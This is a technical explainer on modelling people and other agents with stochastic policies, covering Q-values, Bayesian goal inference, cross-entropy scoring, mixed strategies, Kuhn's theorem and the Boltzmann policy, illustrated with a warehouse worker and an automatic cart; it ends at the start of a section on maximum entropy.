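# Modelling humans and unknown agents with stochastic policies

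## A policy as a description of an agent

A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action an agent might take in each situation. Economists use such policies to describe players of games, roboticists to describe the people around their machines, and computer scientists to describe programs whose code they cannot see. With a stochastic policy, an observer can treat an agent as pursuing a goal and expect mostly sensible steps towards it, without being certain of the next step.

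The modelled agent is the person or machine whose actions the observer wants to predict. Often there is also a controlled system, which is a robot, program or AI whose actions a designer chooses and which has to work alongside the modelled agent.

Suppose a warehouse worker is walking up a corridor to a junction, to fetch something from a shelf in either the left-hand or the right-hand aisle. An automatic cart stands beside the right-hand aisle with a load to carry across it. Crossing takes a while, so the cart cannot just react once the worker is in the aisle. If it crosses and the worker turns right, the cart has to stop abruptly and both lose time. If it waits and the worker turns left, it has waited unnecessarily. The worker is the modelled agent and the cart is the controlled system.

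Real warehouses have this problem. *CARVS* (2026), a paper on routing robots around human workers, describes warehouses where people still pick and pack goods, because robotic grippers cannot handle every product reliably, while robots carry plastic totes through the same narrow aisles. The robots detect and avoid people, and the paper's model assumes collisions are negligible, so a bad prediction mostly causes delays. Petković, Hvězda and colleagues (2020), in *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems*, studied a fleet whose loaded robots can weigh a tonne. The fleet's program gives every robot and worker a path, which the robots always follow but the workers sometimes leave. In simulation, predicting where a straying worker was going and moving robots out of the way increased deliveries by humans by 207 per cent and total deliveries by 28 per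 cent, and reduced encounters between people and robots by 91 per cent, compared with the other methods the team tried.

### States, actions and Q-values

A Markov decision process is the usual way to describe such a case. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definitions. A state, s, describes the situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a forecast of what an action will lead to. In the warehouse, the state consists of the positions of the worker and the cart and whether each aisle is clear. An action, a, is something the agent can do in that state; at the junction, the worker can turn left, turn right or wait. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward, r, is a number that measures how good a step is from the agent's point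 of view. In this example, the worker's reward is 10 for reaching the wanted shelf and −1 for each time step on the way.

A policy, π, is then a rule for acting, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The Q-value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting from s with action a.

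The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. For a walk of a few steps, γ can be 1, so the rewards are simply added up.

Suppose the worker wants to reach the right-hand shelf, two steps from the junction, and takes the quickest route there after the first action. Reaching the shelf earns 10, and each step subtracts 1. Turning right takes two steps, so its Q-value is 8. Waiting for one step first gives 7. Turning left gives 6, because the worker takes one step into the wrong aisle, one step back and two to the shelf. A worker who is tired or looking at a phone loses very little by waiting or turning left, which is one reason to expect the worker to do so sometimes.

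A deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action in each state, and for this worker the obvious one is "turn right". A stochastic policy might have π(right | junction) = 0.7, π(wait | junction) = 0.2 and π(left | junction) = 0.1, which ranks the actions in the same order as their Q-values. The Boltzmann policy, the usual formula for converting Q-values to probabilities, gives similar figures for a suitable setting of its one parameter. The 0.7 may reflect real wavering in the worker or only the observer's ignorance, and the arithmetic is the same either way. Deterministic policies are a special case of stochastic ones, and Osa and colleagues note that the best policy in a Markov decision process is commonly deterministic. An observer who assumes that people optimise perfectly therefore tends to predict one exact action at every step.

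Policies also differ in how much of the past they use. A memoryless policy depends only on the present state. A history-dependent policy, written π(a | s, H), may also use the history H. For example, a worker might find the left shelf empty and return to the junction. If the state records only positions, a memoryless policy has to give this worker the same probabilities as someone who has just arrived. Adding the missing fact ("left shelf checked") to the state can often fix this, if the modeller knows which fact matters. Many current models use the whole history. The planner in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), for example, uses a stochastic policy for pedestrians that takes in the past positions and velocities of everyone in the scene.

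A person walking to a fixed destination can follow a memoryless policy, but an observer who doesn't know the destination may still need to remember the route. *Human Intention Estimation based on Hidden Markov Model Motion Validation* (Petković, Puljiz and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a worker who walks past the turning to one rack and later rounds a corner, after which every step brings the worker closer to both that rack and another one further on. Judged by the current step alone, the two racks are equally likely destinations. But the worker has already passed up the chance to turn towards the first, which suggests the second.

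### One unexpected step

In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2018) point out that deterministic models are easier to learn, since they can use simple structures such as decision trees, and that they make planning easier, since the controlled system has no uncertainty about the other agent's actions. The drawback, they say, is that these models exclude deliberate randomising and mistakes.

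The exclusion is severe because the probability of an observed path is a product, with one factor π(a | s) for each action and one for each transition. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, whatever the agent does afterwards.

Suppose the cart's program has one policy for each shelf, with the left-shelf policy mirroring the right-shelf one, and initially gives each a probability of one half. Such a set of candidate policies, with a probability for each, is a mixture of policies. The worker turns left at the junction, takes a step, turns back, and then turns right, perhaps after misreading a label. Under deterministic policies, a worker who wants the right shelf has zero probability of turning left, so the left turn rules out the right shelf. Turning back rules out the left shelf for the same reason. The program then has no hypotheses left, although the worker is still walking.

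With the stochastic policies, the observer treats the same moves as evidence. The left turn has probability 0.7 under one policy and 0.1 under the other, which makes the odds 7 to 1 for the left shelf. Suppose that inside the aisle, too, a step towards the wanted shelf has probability 0.7 and a step the opposite way has probability 0.1. Then the step back returns the odds to even, and the right turn makes them 7 to 1 for the right shelf, so the detour only delays the observer's conclusion.

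How much a step changes the odds depends on where it happens. In the corridor, both policies give a step forward the same probability, so the odds stay the same however long the worker walks. The junction is a "critical decision point", the term that *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses for states where different goals call for different next actions. The paper measures how critical a state is by how much the action probabilities differ between the goals.

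The collapse to zero hypotheses is a real problem, as Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner's work on goal recognition shows. In *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, written in 2009, Ramírez and Geffner (2016) describe a strict form of their method, which keeps a goal on the list only if some optimal plan for it fits everything the observer has seen. In their example, an agent starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees it go from A to B and later from F to G. Some shortest route to I includes both moves in that order, and so does one to K, but no shortest route to C does, so the method rules out C. This inference is sound as long as the agent never wastes a step.

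*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) gives the example of a walker on an 11-by-11 grid with six possible destinations. The walker takes a somewhat indirect path to destination E. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier, strict method accepts a destination only if the observed path is part of a shortest route to it, so it rules out all six, including E. Their new method compares, for each destination, the shortest route that includes the observed moves with the shortest route that does not. The method assigns a destination a lower probability the more the first route exceeds the second in length. It ranks A, B and C highest up to step 3, D and C after step 7, and only E after step 11.

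In navigation, a wandering walker is closer to the normal case than to a special one. Masters and Sardina argue in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that some noise should be expected in any observed route, and that any noise makes the route suboptimal.

Game theorists met the same problem. In a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, every player makes one definite choice, the best reply to the others' choices. In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2018) observe that a single deviant choice falsifies such a prediction, and that models with random errors avoid these "zero-likelihood problems". In the centipede game, a well-known case, two players take turns either ending the game or passing. Both could gain if they passed for a while, but in the standard equilibrium the first player ends the game at once, so the first of the five possible outcomes has probability 1. *A Statistical View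 of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) rejects this as clearly not a good model for the data, in which people do pass.

Designers can always patch a deterministic model after the fact. Albrecht and Stone describe a method that represents the other agent as a small automaton and adds states and links whenever an action contradicts it. In the warehouse study of 2020, Petković and colleagues drew an ellipse around each stretch of the assigned path and counted a worker as straying only after four consecutive readings outside it, because people sway as they walk. Patches like these work well enough for the kinds of error their designers had in mind, but the model still gives other kinds probability zero.

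### Scoring a model with cross-entropy

A model that is right 99 times in 100 and one that is never right are both "refuted", so comparing them requires a finer measure. A common measure is cross-entropy, the average logarithmic loss over all the observed actions. The logarithmic loss for an action is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to it. This loss is 0 if the model gave the action probability 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks, so lower cross-entropy is better.

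Say ten workers, all of whom want the right shelf, come to the junction. Nine turn right and one turns left. With natural logarithms, −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.357 and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303, so the two policies score as follows:

Stochastic policy: (9 × 0.357 + 1 × 2.303) / 10 ≈ 0.55

Deterministic policy: (9 × 0 + 1 × ∞) / 10 = ∞

A model that gives each of the three actions a probability of one third scores about 1.10, and the best possible score on these ten workers, from a model with 0.9 on right and 0.1 on left, is about 0.33. If the deterministic model's zeros are replaced with tiny probabilities, so that it puts 0.998 on right and 0.001 on each of the other actions, it still scores 0.69, which is worse than the 0.7 policy. Almost all of that score comes from the one worker who turned left. Overconfidence and vagueness both raise the cross-entropy, so a stochastic model can score badly even though no single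 action can refute it.

The deterministic model predicts nine out of ten actions correctly, which is enough for some uses. The stochastic policy does equally well if its most probable action counts as its prediction. It also estimates how often a worker does something else, which the cart needs in order to weigh crossing against waiting.

### Goal-directed policies and frequency tables

The probabilities so far need not have anything to do with a goal, and the observer could get them by counting. If 100 earlier workers came to the junction on their way to the right shelf, and 70 turned right, 20 waited and 10 turned left, the counts give the same 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The oldest methods in the survey by Albrecht and Stone work like this. In "fictitious play", which dates from 1951, each player models the other using the frequencies of the other's past moves. Later versions keep separate counts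 for different circumstances.

A policy is goal-directed, as we use the term here, if its probabilities depend on how the actions affect some reward. We can test for this by changing the consequences of the actions. Suppose a pallet now blocks the entrance to the right-hand aisle, but the worker can still reach the right shelf from the junction in five steps, through the left-hand aisle. Turning left now has a Q-value of 10 − 5 = 5. Turning right or waiting wastes a step, so each has a Q-value of 4.

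| Action at the junction | Share of past workers | Q-value, aisle clear | Q-value, aisle blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 0.7 | 8 | 4 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 6 | 5 |

The frequency table still assigns probability 0.7 to turning right, into the pallet, and will do so until enough new workers have passed to shift the counts. A goal-directed policy immediately shifts probability to the left turn, even though the worker's goal hasn't changed. No amount of data from the junction could have distinguished the two models while the aisle was clear.

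This ability to carry over to new circumstances is the main reason for including a reward in the model. *Human Intention Recognition in Flexible Robotized Warehouses based on Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses it directly. Moves towards a rack have higher values than moves away from it, and the program infers the worker's likely destination from those values. Counting also requires more data as the number of circumstances grows. If behaviour may depend on the last ten observations and each can take three values, a full table needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, separate distributions, most of which the observer will never have the data to fill.

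Describing an agent by its reward also has drawbacks. We have to assume that the agent is roughly sensible about pursuing the reward, and we have to recompute the values whenever the surroundings change. In their 2018 paper, Petković and colleagues dropped an earlier version of their method because robots in a large warehouse constantly block and unblock paths, so the values needed recomputing too often. They switched to a map of nodes and links, on which the program deletes a blocked link and recalculates the distances.

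An observer can also combine different kinds of model for the same person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests modelling a human as acting from habit with some probability and otherwise choosing by Q-values, with some error. If workers act from habit in three turns out of ten at the junction, a few will head for the right-hand aisle even when they can plainly see the pallet.

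## Randomness in the agent and ignorance in the observer

Suppose the cart's program gives a left turn at the junction a probability of 0.5. The number could mean that the worker chooses at random, perhaps because both shelves hold the same product. It could also mean that the worker has a definite destination that the program can't determine. Or it could mean that half of the workers who come to the junction turn left, though each of those workers may turn left every time.

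Game theorists have long disagreed about whether the probabilities in a "mixed strategy", their term for a choice with probabilities attached, should stand for randomness in the agent or ignorance in the observer. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, points out that two readings of a mixed strategy give the same number. If a fraction p of a population always takes a certain action, someone who meets a randomly drawn member faces that action with probability p. The same holds if every member takes the action with probability p each time. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the stable pattern could be that everyone tosses a coin, or that half of the players always show heads and half always show tails.

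People sometimes randomise on purpose. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in lecture notes also called *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, mention poker players who bluff at random and governments that pick taxpayers at random to audit. But they argue that people mostly do this to influence others, and that the standard theory leaves out this motive. A tax authority, for instance, wants taxpayers to know how it audits. Under another interpretation in the notes, each player takes a single action, and the probabilities are the other players' beliefs about it. Rubinstein (1991) had already complained that the conventional interpretation of "strategy" doesn't match how theorists use the concept, which often leads to confusion.

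Experimental data rarely settle whether people are randomising or only seem random to an observer who lacks information. The lecture notes report results for a simple two-player game in which, according to the theory, both players should choose option A with probability one third. Of 2,049 people in the first role, 65 per cent chose A, and of 1,780 in the second role, 18 per cent did. The theory clearly predicted these choices badly, but we can't tell from the percentages whether any single participant was randomising.

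### Updating on the worker's steps

The difference matters when the observer sees the same person more than once. Suppose the worker is restocking one of the two shelves, returns to the junction for another box after each trip, and never waits. On each visit, the worker's first step is towards that shelf with probability 0.9 and towards the other with probability 0.1. The program is not told which shelf the worker is restocking, so it uses a mixture of two policies, one for each shelf, with probability 0.5 each.

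The worker steps left. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that a worker with that goal would take this step, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(left shelf | left step) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

To predict the next visit, the program averages the two policies with the new weights:

P(next step left) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

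A second left step raises the odds for the left shelf to 81 to 1 and the prediction to 0.89. Further left steps bring the prediction closer to 0.9 but never past it, because a worker who wants the left shelf still steps right one time in ten. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses the same two calculations to model how people interpret each other's movements.

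The program could instead average the two policies at the start into one memoryless policy, which gives left a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Because the state is the same at every visit, the prediction stays at 0.5 even after a hundred left steps. The general reason, given in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), is that once the states are known, actions are independent of each other under a single memoryless policy but not under a mixture of them.

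The table compares these predictions with those for a workforce in which half of the people always step left and half always step right.

| Probability of a left step | At first | After one left step | After two left steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worker tosses a coin at each visit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unknown shelf, 0.9 towards it | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Half always left, half always right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

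A mixture can also represent habits when the goal is not in doubt. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a commuter who can take route A, B or C to work. Route B is the best, but the commuter has taken A on each of the last four days. A single stochastic policy centred on the best route still confidently predicts B for the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, with higher probabilities for policies that earn more reward, and update them as the person acts. Their model predicts A. They argue that people tend to repeat themselves because of consistent biases, muscle memory or limited thinking time, so an odd choice is evidence about later choices. They also found that past actions are more informative when the candidate policies are closer to deterministic, which is the pattern in the table.

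### Kuhn's theorem

The program doesn't need the two shelves to make its predictions. It could use a single history-dependent policy for the worker, which gives left a probability of 0.5 at the first visit, 0.82 after one left step, 0.89 after two, and so on for every possible history. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that this replacement is always possible under one condition.

In Kuhn's setting, a complete plan names an action for every situation in which a player might have to choose. A player with a mixed strategy picks one complete plan at random before the game starts and then follows it. A player with a "behaviour strategy" picks an action at random at each decision. Players have perfect recall if they never forget their own earlier moves or anything they once knew. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states that, with perfect recall, for every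 mixed strategy there is a behaviour strategy that gives the same probability to every final outcome. This theorem also covers the mixture of two stochastic policies, because drawing a shelf and then a series of steps amounts to drawing a complete plan.

We can check this for two visits. Under the mixture, the probability of two left steps is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. The history-dependent policy gives 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. The memoryless average gives only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

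The equivalence fails without perfect recall, as the textbook shows with a one-player game. The player turns left or right twice, but forgets the first turn before making the second. The player can draw a complete plan at random, choosing "left, left" or "right, right" with probability ½ each, so that the outcomes LL, LR, RL and RR have probabilities ½, 0, 0 and ½. If the player instead randomises each turn separately, going left with probability p at the first and q at the second, then LR has probability p(1 − q). This is zero only if p = 0, in which case LL never happens, or q = 1, in which case RR never happens. A memoryless policy at the junction is even more restricted, since p and q have to be equal.

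*Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (2021) proves that perfect recall is also necessary, in a framework that includes Kuhn's original games. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the theorem to players who are unaware of some of the game's possibilities, again assuming perfect recall.

Information in the state can replace memory, as with the empty left shelf earlier. Suppose the worker steps left and right along one aisle, from a starting point given to the program, instead of returning to the junction. The worker's position, measured from that point, is then the number of left steps minus right steps. In this example the odds between the shelves depend only on that difference, so a memoryless policy that uses the position makes the same predictions as the mixture.

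A memoryless policy can also reproduce certain averages, whatever the state records. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that for any history-dependent policy there is a memoryless one with the same expected number of visits to each combination of state and action, under mild conditions. Their smallest example, which has one state and two actions, can be put in terms of a warehouse worker who always carries exactly four boxes and then goes home. The memoryless equivalent carries another box with probability 4/5 and goes home with probability 1/5, each time. Both carry four boxes on average, but one in five of the memoryless workers goes home without carrying any. Expected total reward depends only on these averages, so a memoryless policy is good enough for estimating how much work gets done over many shifts, but not for predicting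 what a particular worker will do next. Laroche and colleagues also show that any course of events the original policy can produce has some probability under the memoryless one, which avoids the problem of zero probabilities.

### Deterministic choices that look random

Behaviour can appear random when nobody is randomising. The economist John Harsanyi's 1973 purification theorem makes this precise. It addresses a puzzle about mixed-strategy equilibrium. A player who mixes two actions in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from both, or they would always take the better one. But then the player has no reason to keep to the required probabilities. Harsanyi proposed that each player's payoffs fluctuate slightly in ways the other players cannot see.

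Two workers with trolleys meet in an aisle too narrow for both. Each can give way or go on. If both give way, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one does, that worker gets 2 and the other gets 4. If neither does, they are stuck and both get 0. When the other worker gives way with probability 2/3, giving way has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3, and going on has an expected payoff of 2/3 × 4 = 8/3. So it is an equilibrium if each independently gives way with probability 2/3.

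In a version of the game with private information, giving way lowers each worker's payoff by an extra amount, which depends on how much of a hurry the worker is in and is uniformly distributed between −A and A. (The amount is negative for a worker who would like a rest.) Only the worker knows this amount. In the new equilibrium, each worker follows a deterministic rule of giving way if the amount is below a threshold. With A = 1, the threshold is 0.2 and each worker gives way 60 per cent of the time. With A = 0.1, each gives way 66 per cent of the time, and the frequency approaches 2/3 as A shrinks to zero. When A is small, an outsider who can't see who is in a hurry observes almost the same frequencies as if both workers were rolling dice.

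The theorem holds for almost all games, but it assumes that the private fluctuations are independent between players and slightly affect each player's payoffs. Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a looser version of the idea, in which people act on private information that makes no difference to their payoffs. They object that people usually have reasons for what they do, and that the predictions would be fragile. If a manager's decisions depend on what he or she had for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change those decisions. Osborne and Rubinstein add that anyone who relies on this interpretation should specify the hidden factors, which theorists rarely do.

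When an observer meets the same worker repeatedly, how much earlier meetings help with prediction depends on how long the private information lasts. If the worker's hurry comes and goes between meetings, earlier meetings don't help, just as earlier rolls of a die don't help predict the next. If the worker is behind schedule all day, one refusal to give way is evidence that the worker will refuse again, as in the junction example.

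### Goals that change midway

The update at the junction assumes that the worker restocks the same shelf throughout. After ten left steps, the odds for the left shelf are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the worker then switches to the right shelf, the program needs ten right steps to return to even odds.

The program can fix this by allowing for a change of goal. If it assumes that the worker switches shelves with probability 0.1 between visits, it is less certain while the goal stays the same. The predicted probability of another left step is 0.76 instead of 0.82 after one left step, and 0.80 instead of 0.89 after two. But after ten left steps, a single right step brings the odds close to even, and a second raises the probability of the right-hand shelf to 0.91.

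People seem to make similar allowances when they interpret movement. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze and asked which of three marked objects it was heading for. The average judgements correlated at 0.82 with a model in which the goal is fixed, and at 0.97 with one in which it can change. When another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.95. A crude rule based only on the latest move did nearly as well as the changing-goal model, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.91. It fell short mainly when the latest moves were ambiguous but the earlier route was informative. For example, if the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people took this as evidence against the object the gap led to. The experiments measure how people attribute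 goals to a dot, so they don't show how often real goals change.

*Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment* deals with hospitals, where staff goals change constantly as emergencies arise. Its model keeps a probability for each possible intention and uses these probabilities to forecast where a person will go. The model did well at predicting human players who controlled a nurse in a simulated hospital.

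At the extreme, the agent draws a new goal at every step. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy distinguish this case from a fixed "type", their word for a complete way of behaving, in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015). They describe earlier experiments with human players in which the program allowed for people switching between several simple types, instead of using one complicated type. Most programs multiply the probabilities of all past actions, as we did at the junction, and Albrecht and colleagues show that this can lead to incorrect beliefs. For instance, if the worker picks a shelf at random on each visit, with equal chances, a hundred visits could easily include ten more left steps than right. A program that multiplies the probabilities would then assign almost all of its belief to the worker always wanting the left shelf.

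### Several policies for one goal

An observer may know the goal and still not know how the person will pursue it. Ghose and colleagues, whose work on critical decision points came up earlier, give their robot a "policy bank" for each goal. The bank for an omelette, say, contains different workable orders for adding the ingredients. In a game of hide-and-seek, the bank for a particular corner contains different evasive routes that end there. To judge how well an action fits a goal, the robot averages over the policies in the bank with equal weights:

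π̄(a | s, H, g) = (1/n) × [π₁(a | s, H) + … + πₙ(a | s, H)]

Here g is the goal and n is the number of policies in its bank. The robot then uses these averages to apply Bayes' rule to the goals. Ghose and colleagues assume that people may vary their actions during a task but do not switch goals.

The equal weights can discard evidence about a person's goal, as an example in the corridor before the junction shows. Suppose that people heading for the left shelf keep to either the near wall or the far wall all the way, while people heading for the right shelf pick a side at random at each step. If someone takes ten steps along the near wall, the formula gives each step probability 0.5 under both goals, so the robot learns nothing about the goal. If the robot weighed the policies as whole plans, the ten steps would have probability 1/2 under the first goal and 1/1,024 under the second, which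 would favour the left shelf by a factor of 512. The memoryless average loses information in the same way, but here the loss occurs within a single goal. A designer can avoid it by updating the weights within each bank, or by writing policies that take the history into account, which the formula allows.

Ghose and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each recipe from a whole sequence of actions in their simulated kitchen, because a recipe's steps can come in too many orders to use the formula directly. This kind of network can pick up links between earlier and later actions. They generated 10,000 valid sequences for each of 30 recipes, and the network identified the right recipe in about 84 per cent of the sequences held back for testing. They attribute most of the errors to recipes that share their early steps.

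### What observation can separate

An observer who sees one step from each of many workers cannot tell the three rows of the earlier table apart, because half of the steps go left in each case. Two steps from each worker are enough, given a reasonable number of workers. The share whose second step goes the same way as the first is 50 per cent if everyone tosses a coin, 82 per cent if everyone has a lasting goal and follows it nine times in ten, and 100 per cent if everyone always goes the same way. The observer must know which steps belong to the same person, so a warehouse that keeps only total counts cannot make this comparison.

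Cross-entropy shows how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the goal. When workers have lasting goals, the mixture's average score is 0.69 at the first visit, 0.47 at the second and 0.41 at the third, and it approaches 0.33 with more visits. The memoryless average scores 0.69 every time. A program that knew the shelf from the start would score 0.33 immediately, so about half of the initial uncertainty is ignorance of the goal. The rest may also be ignorance, because a worker who steps the wrong way one time in ten might do so whenever a label is smudged, and a program that could read the labels would predict those steps.

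Some differences don't show up in the recorded steps. A worker who tosses a coin at every visit and one who acts on a fresh mood at every visit produce the same data. Kuhn's theorem also works in reverse, so we can describe any history-dependent stochastic policy as a random choice of one deterministic plan at the start. No record of steps, however long, can show whether the chance came in at the start or along the way. To find out, the observer needs another kind of information, such as the worker's picking list.

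This distinction may not matter for prediction alone. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer showing that if the observer's beliefs assign nonzero probability to everything that can happen, the observer's predictions become arbitrarily close to the true probabilities of future play. The requirement is stricter than it sounds because it applies to entire infinite sequences of play.

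Suppose a worker alternates between left and right to restock both shelves. After each left step, the mixture of two fixed goals gives another left step a probability of 0.82, but the worker steps right, which returns the odds to even. The mixture's cross-entropy is 1.20, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss, even though the worker is perfectly regular. The probabilities of the two goals always add up to 1, and as Albrecht and Stone note, a program cannot tell from such beliefs that the true behaviour is missing from its list. Albrecht and colleagues therefore add a separate statistical test, which runs during the interaction and checks whether the observed actions could plausibly have come from the assumed behaviour.

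## The Boltzmann policy and the arguments for it

The usual way to turn Q-values into probabilities, as mentioned earlier, is the Boltzmann policy:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over every action a′ available in state s, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. Economists call the formula "logit" and computer scientists call it "softmax". The table applies the formula to the worker at the junction, who wants the right-hand shelf.

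| Action | Q-value | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | 8 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| Wait | 7 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| Turn left | 6 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

The odds between two actions are exp(β × the difference in their Q-values). Each wasted time step divides an action's odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 5. No action gets a probability of zero. If a pallet blocks the right-hand aisle, so that the Q-values become 4, 4 and 5, the formula with β = 1 immediately raises the probability of a left turn from 0.09 to 0.58.

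### The soft Bellman equation

The Q-values in the table assume that the worker makes no mistakes after the first step. But someone who errs at the junction will probably err again later. The usual way to apply the formula to a whole sequence of choices is the soft Bellman equation, which computes the value V of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of V(s′)

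V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s, a))

In the ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a perfect optimiser, V(s) is the largest Q-value. The soft value approaches this maximum as β grows but is higher for any finite β. At the junction, with the Q-values above and β = 1, the ordinary value is 8 and the soft value is 8.41.

The soft value is the average Q-value under the policy plus 1/β times the policy's entropy. The entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Here the average is 7.58 and the entropy is 0.83. "Soft" Q-values add a bonus for every later choice to the expected reward. This bonus seems odd at first, because a worker who sometimes turns the wrong way earns less than 8, not more.

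When actions have deterministic outcomes and γ = 1, the agent behaves as if it had compared whole paths at the start. Each step has probability exp(β(Q − V)), and the intermediate V terms cancel when these probabilities are multiplied along a path. The probability of a complete path is therefore proportional to exp(β × its total reward).

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). It is convenient because the probabilities for a full set of options then determine those for every smaller set (Betancourt, 2026, *Discrete Choice Modeling*). If the worker at β = 1 can no longer wait because someone is pushing a trolley from behind, we rescale the other two probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12.

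Luce proved that probabilities satisfying his axiom have the form v(a) / Σ v(a′), where v is a positive number attached to each option. The Boltzmann policy is the case v = exp(βQ). The axiom alone doesn't require the exponential. Setting v = Q also satisfies it and gives the worker probabilities of 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29. But with v = Q, a bonus of 100 that the worker earns for finishing the shift, whatever happens at the junction, would make the three actions almost equally likely.

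Two more premises rule this out. The odds between two actions must depend only on the difference between their Q-values, and a better action must have a higher probability. Turning right beats waiting by 1, and waiting beats turning left by 1, so both pairs have the same odds, say k to 1. Turning right therefore beats turning left by 2, with odds of k² to 1. In general, odds multiply when differences add, and only an exponential function does this. The parameter β is the logarithm of k.

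The argument needs at least three actions. With only two, any steadily increasing function of the difference would satisfy the premises, as long as the two probabilities sum to 1. The argument also shows that the policy of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 used earlier for this worker isn't quite a Boltzmann policy, since its odds are 3.5 to 1 for the first pair and 2 to 1 for the second. The Boltzmann policy that best fits such a worker, measured by cross-entropy, has β ≈ 1.06 and gives probabilities of 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08.

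### Noisy judgements

Another derivation starts from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 suggestion that people perceive each option's value with some random error and choose whichever seems best at that moment. Thurstone tentatively assumed that the errors were normally distributed, because the results fitted the experimental data closely. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, asked which error distribution would lead to Luce's axiom instead.

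Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that the Boltzmann policy results when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. In its standard form, this distribution gives an error below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)), and a Gumbel error is minus the logarithm of an exponentially distributed waiting time. Choosing the action with the highest perceived value is therefore equivalent to choosing the action whose random clock rings first, where the clock for action a rings at a rate proportional to exp(βQ(a)). The probability that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is the Boltzmann formula. The errors have a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so when β = 1 the worker typically misjudges each action by a little more than one time step.

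Yellott and the economist Daniel McFadden separately proved the converse, that among independent errors with a common distribution, only Gumbel errors produce Luce's axiom. Yellott's version holds for experiments in which people choose from sets of three as well as from pairs. Choices from pairs alone are not enough to single out Gumbel errors, and Thurstone's normal errors predict almost the same choices from pairs.

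Matějka and McKay (2015) write in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why people's errors would follow a Gumbel distribution. Yellott offers a partial one. Suppose a person chooses between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between ten identical cups of coffee, ten of tea and ten glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the total probability of coffee should stay the same. In Thurstone's model, the person now picks the best-looking of thirty drinks, so only the highest of the ten errors matters for each kind. The highest of ten Gumbel errors also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted upwards by a fixed amount. This shift is the same for all three kinds, so the probabilities don't change. Yellott proves that no other error distribution in this class keeps the probabilities the same for every number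 of copies.

The apparent errors can also come from what the observer doesn't know. The textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits an option's utility into a part the researcher knows and a part the researcher treats as random. A worker might always choose the best action given a sore knee or a half-remembered instruction. To an observer who knows about neither, the worker's choices would still follow Boltzmann probabilities if these hidden factors had the right distribution. This resembles Harsanyi's trolley game, in which a deterministic rule with private information looks random from outside.

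### Maximum entropy

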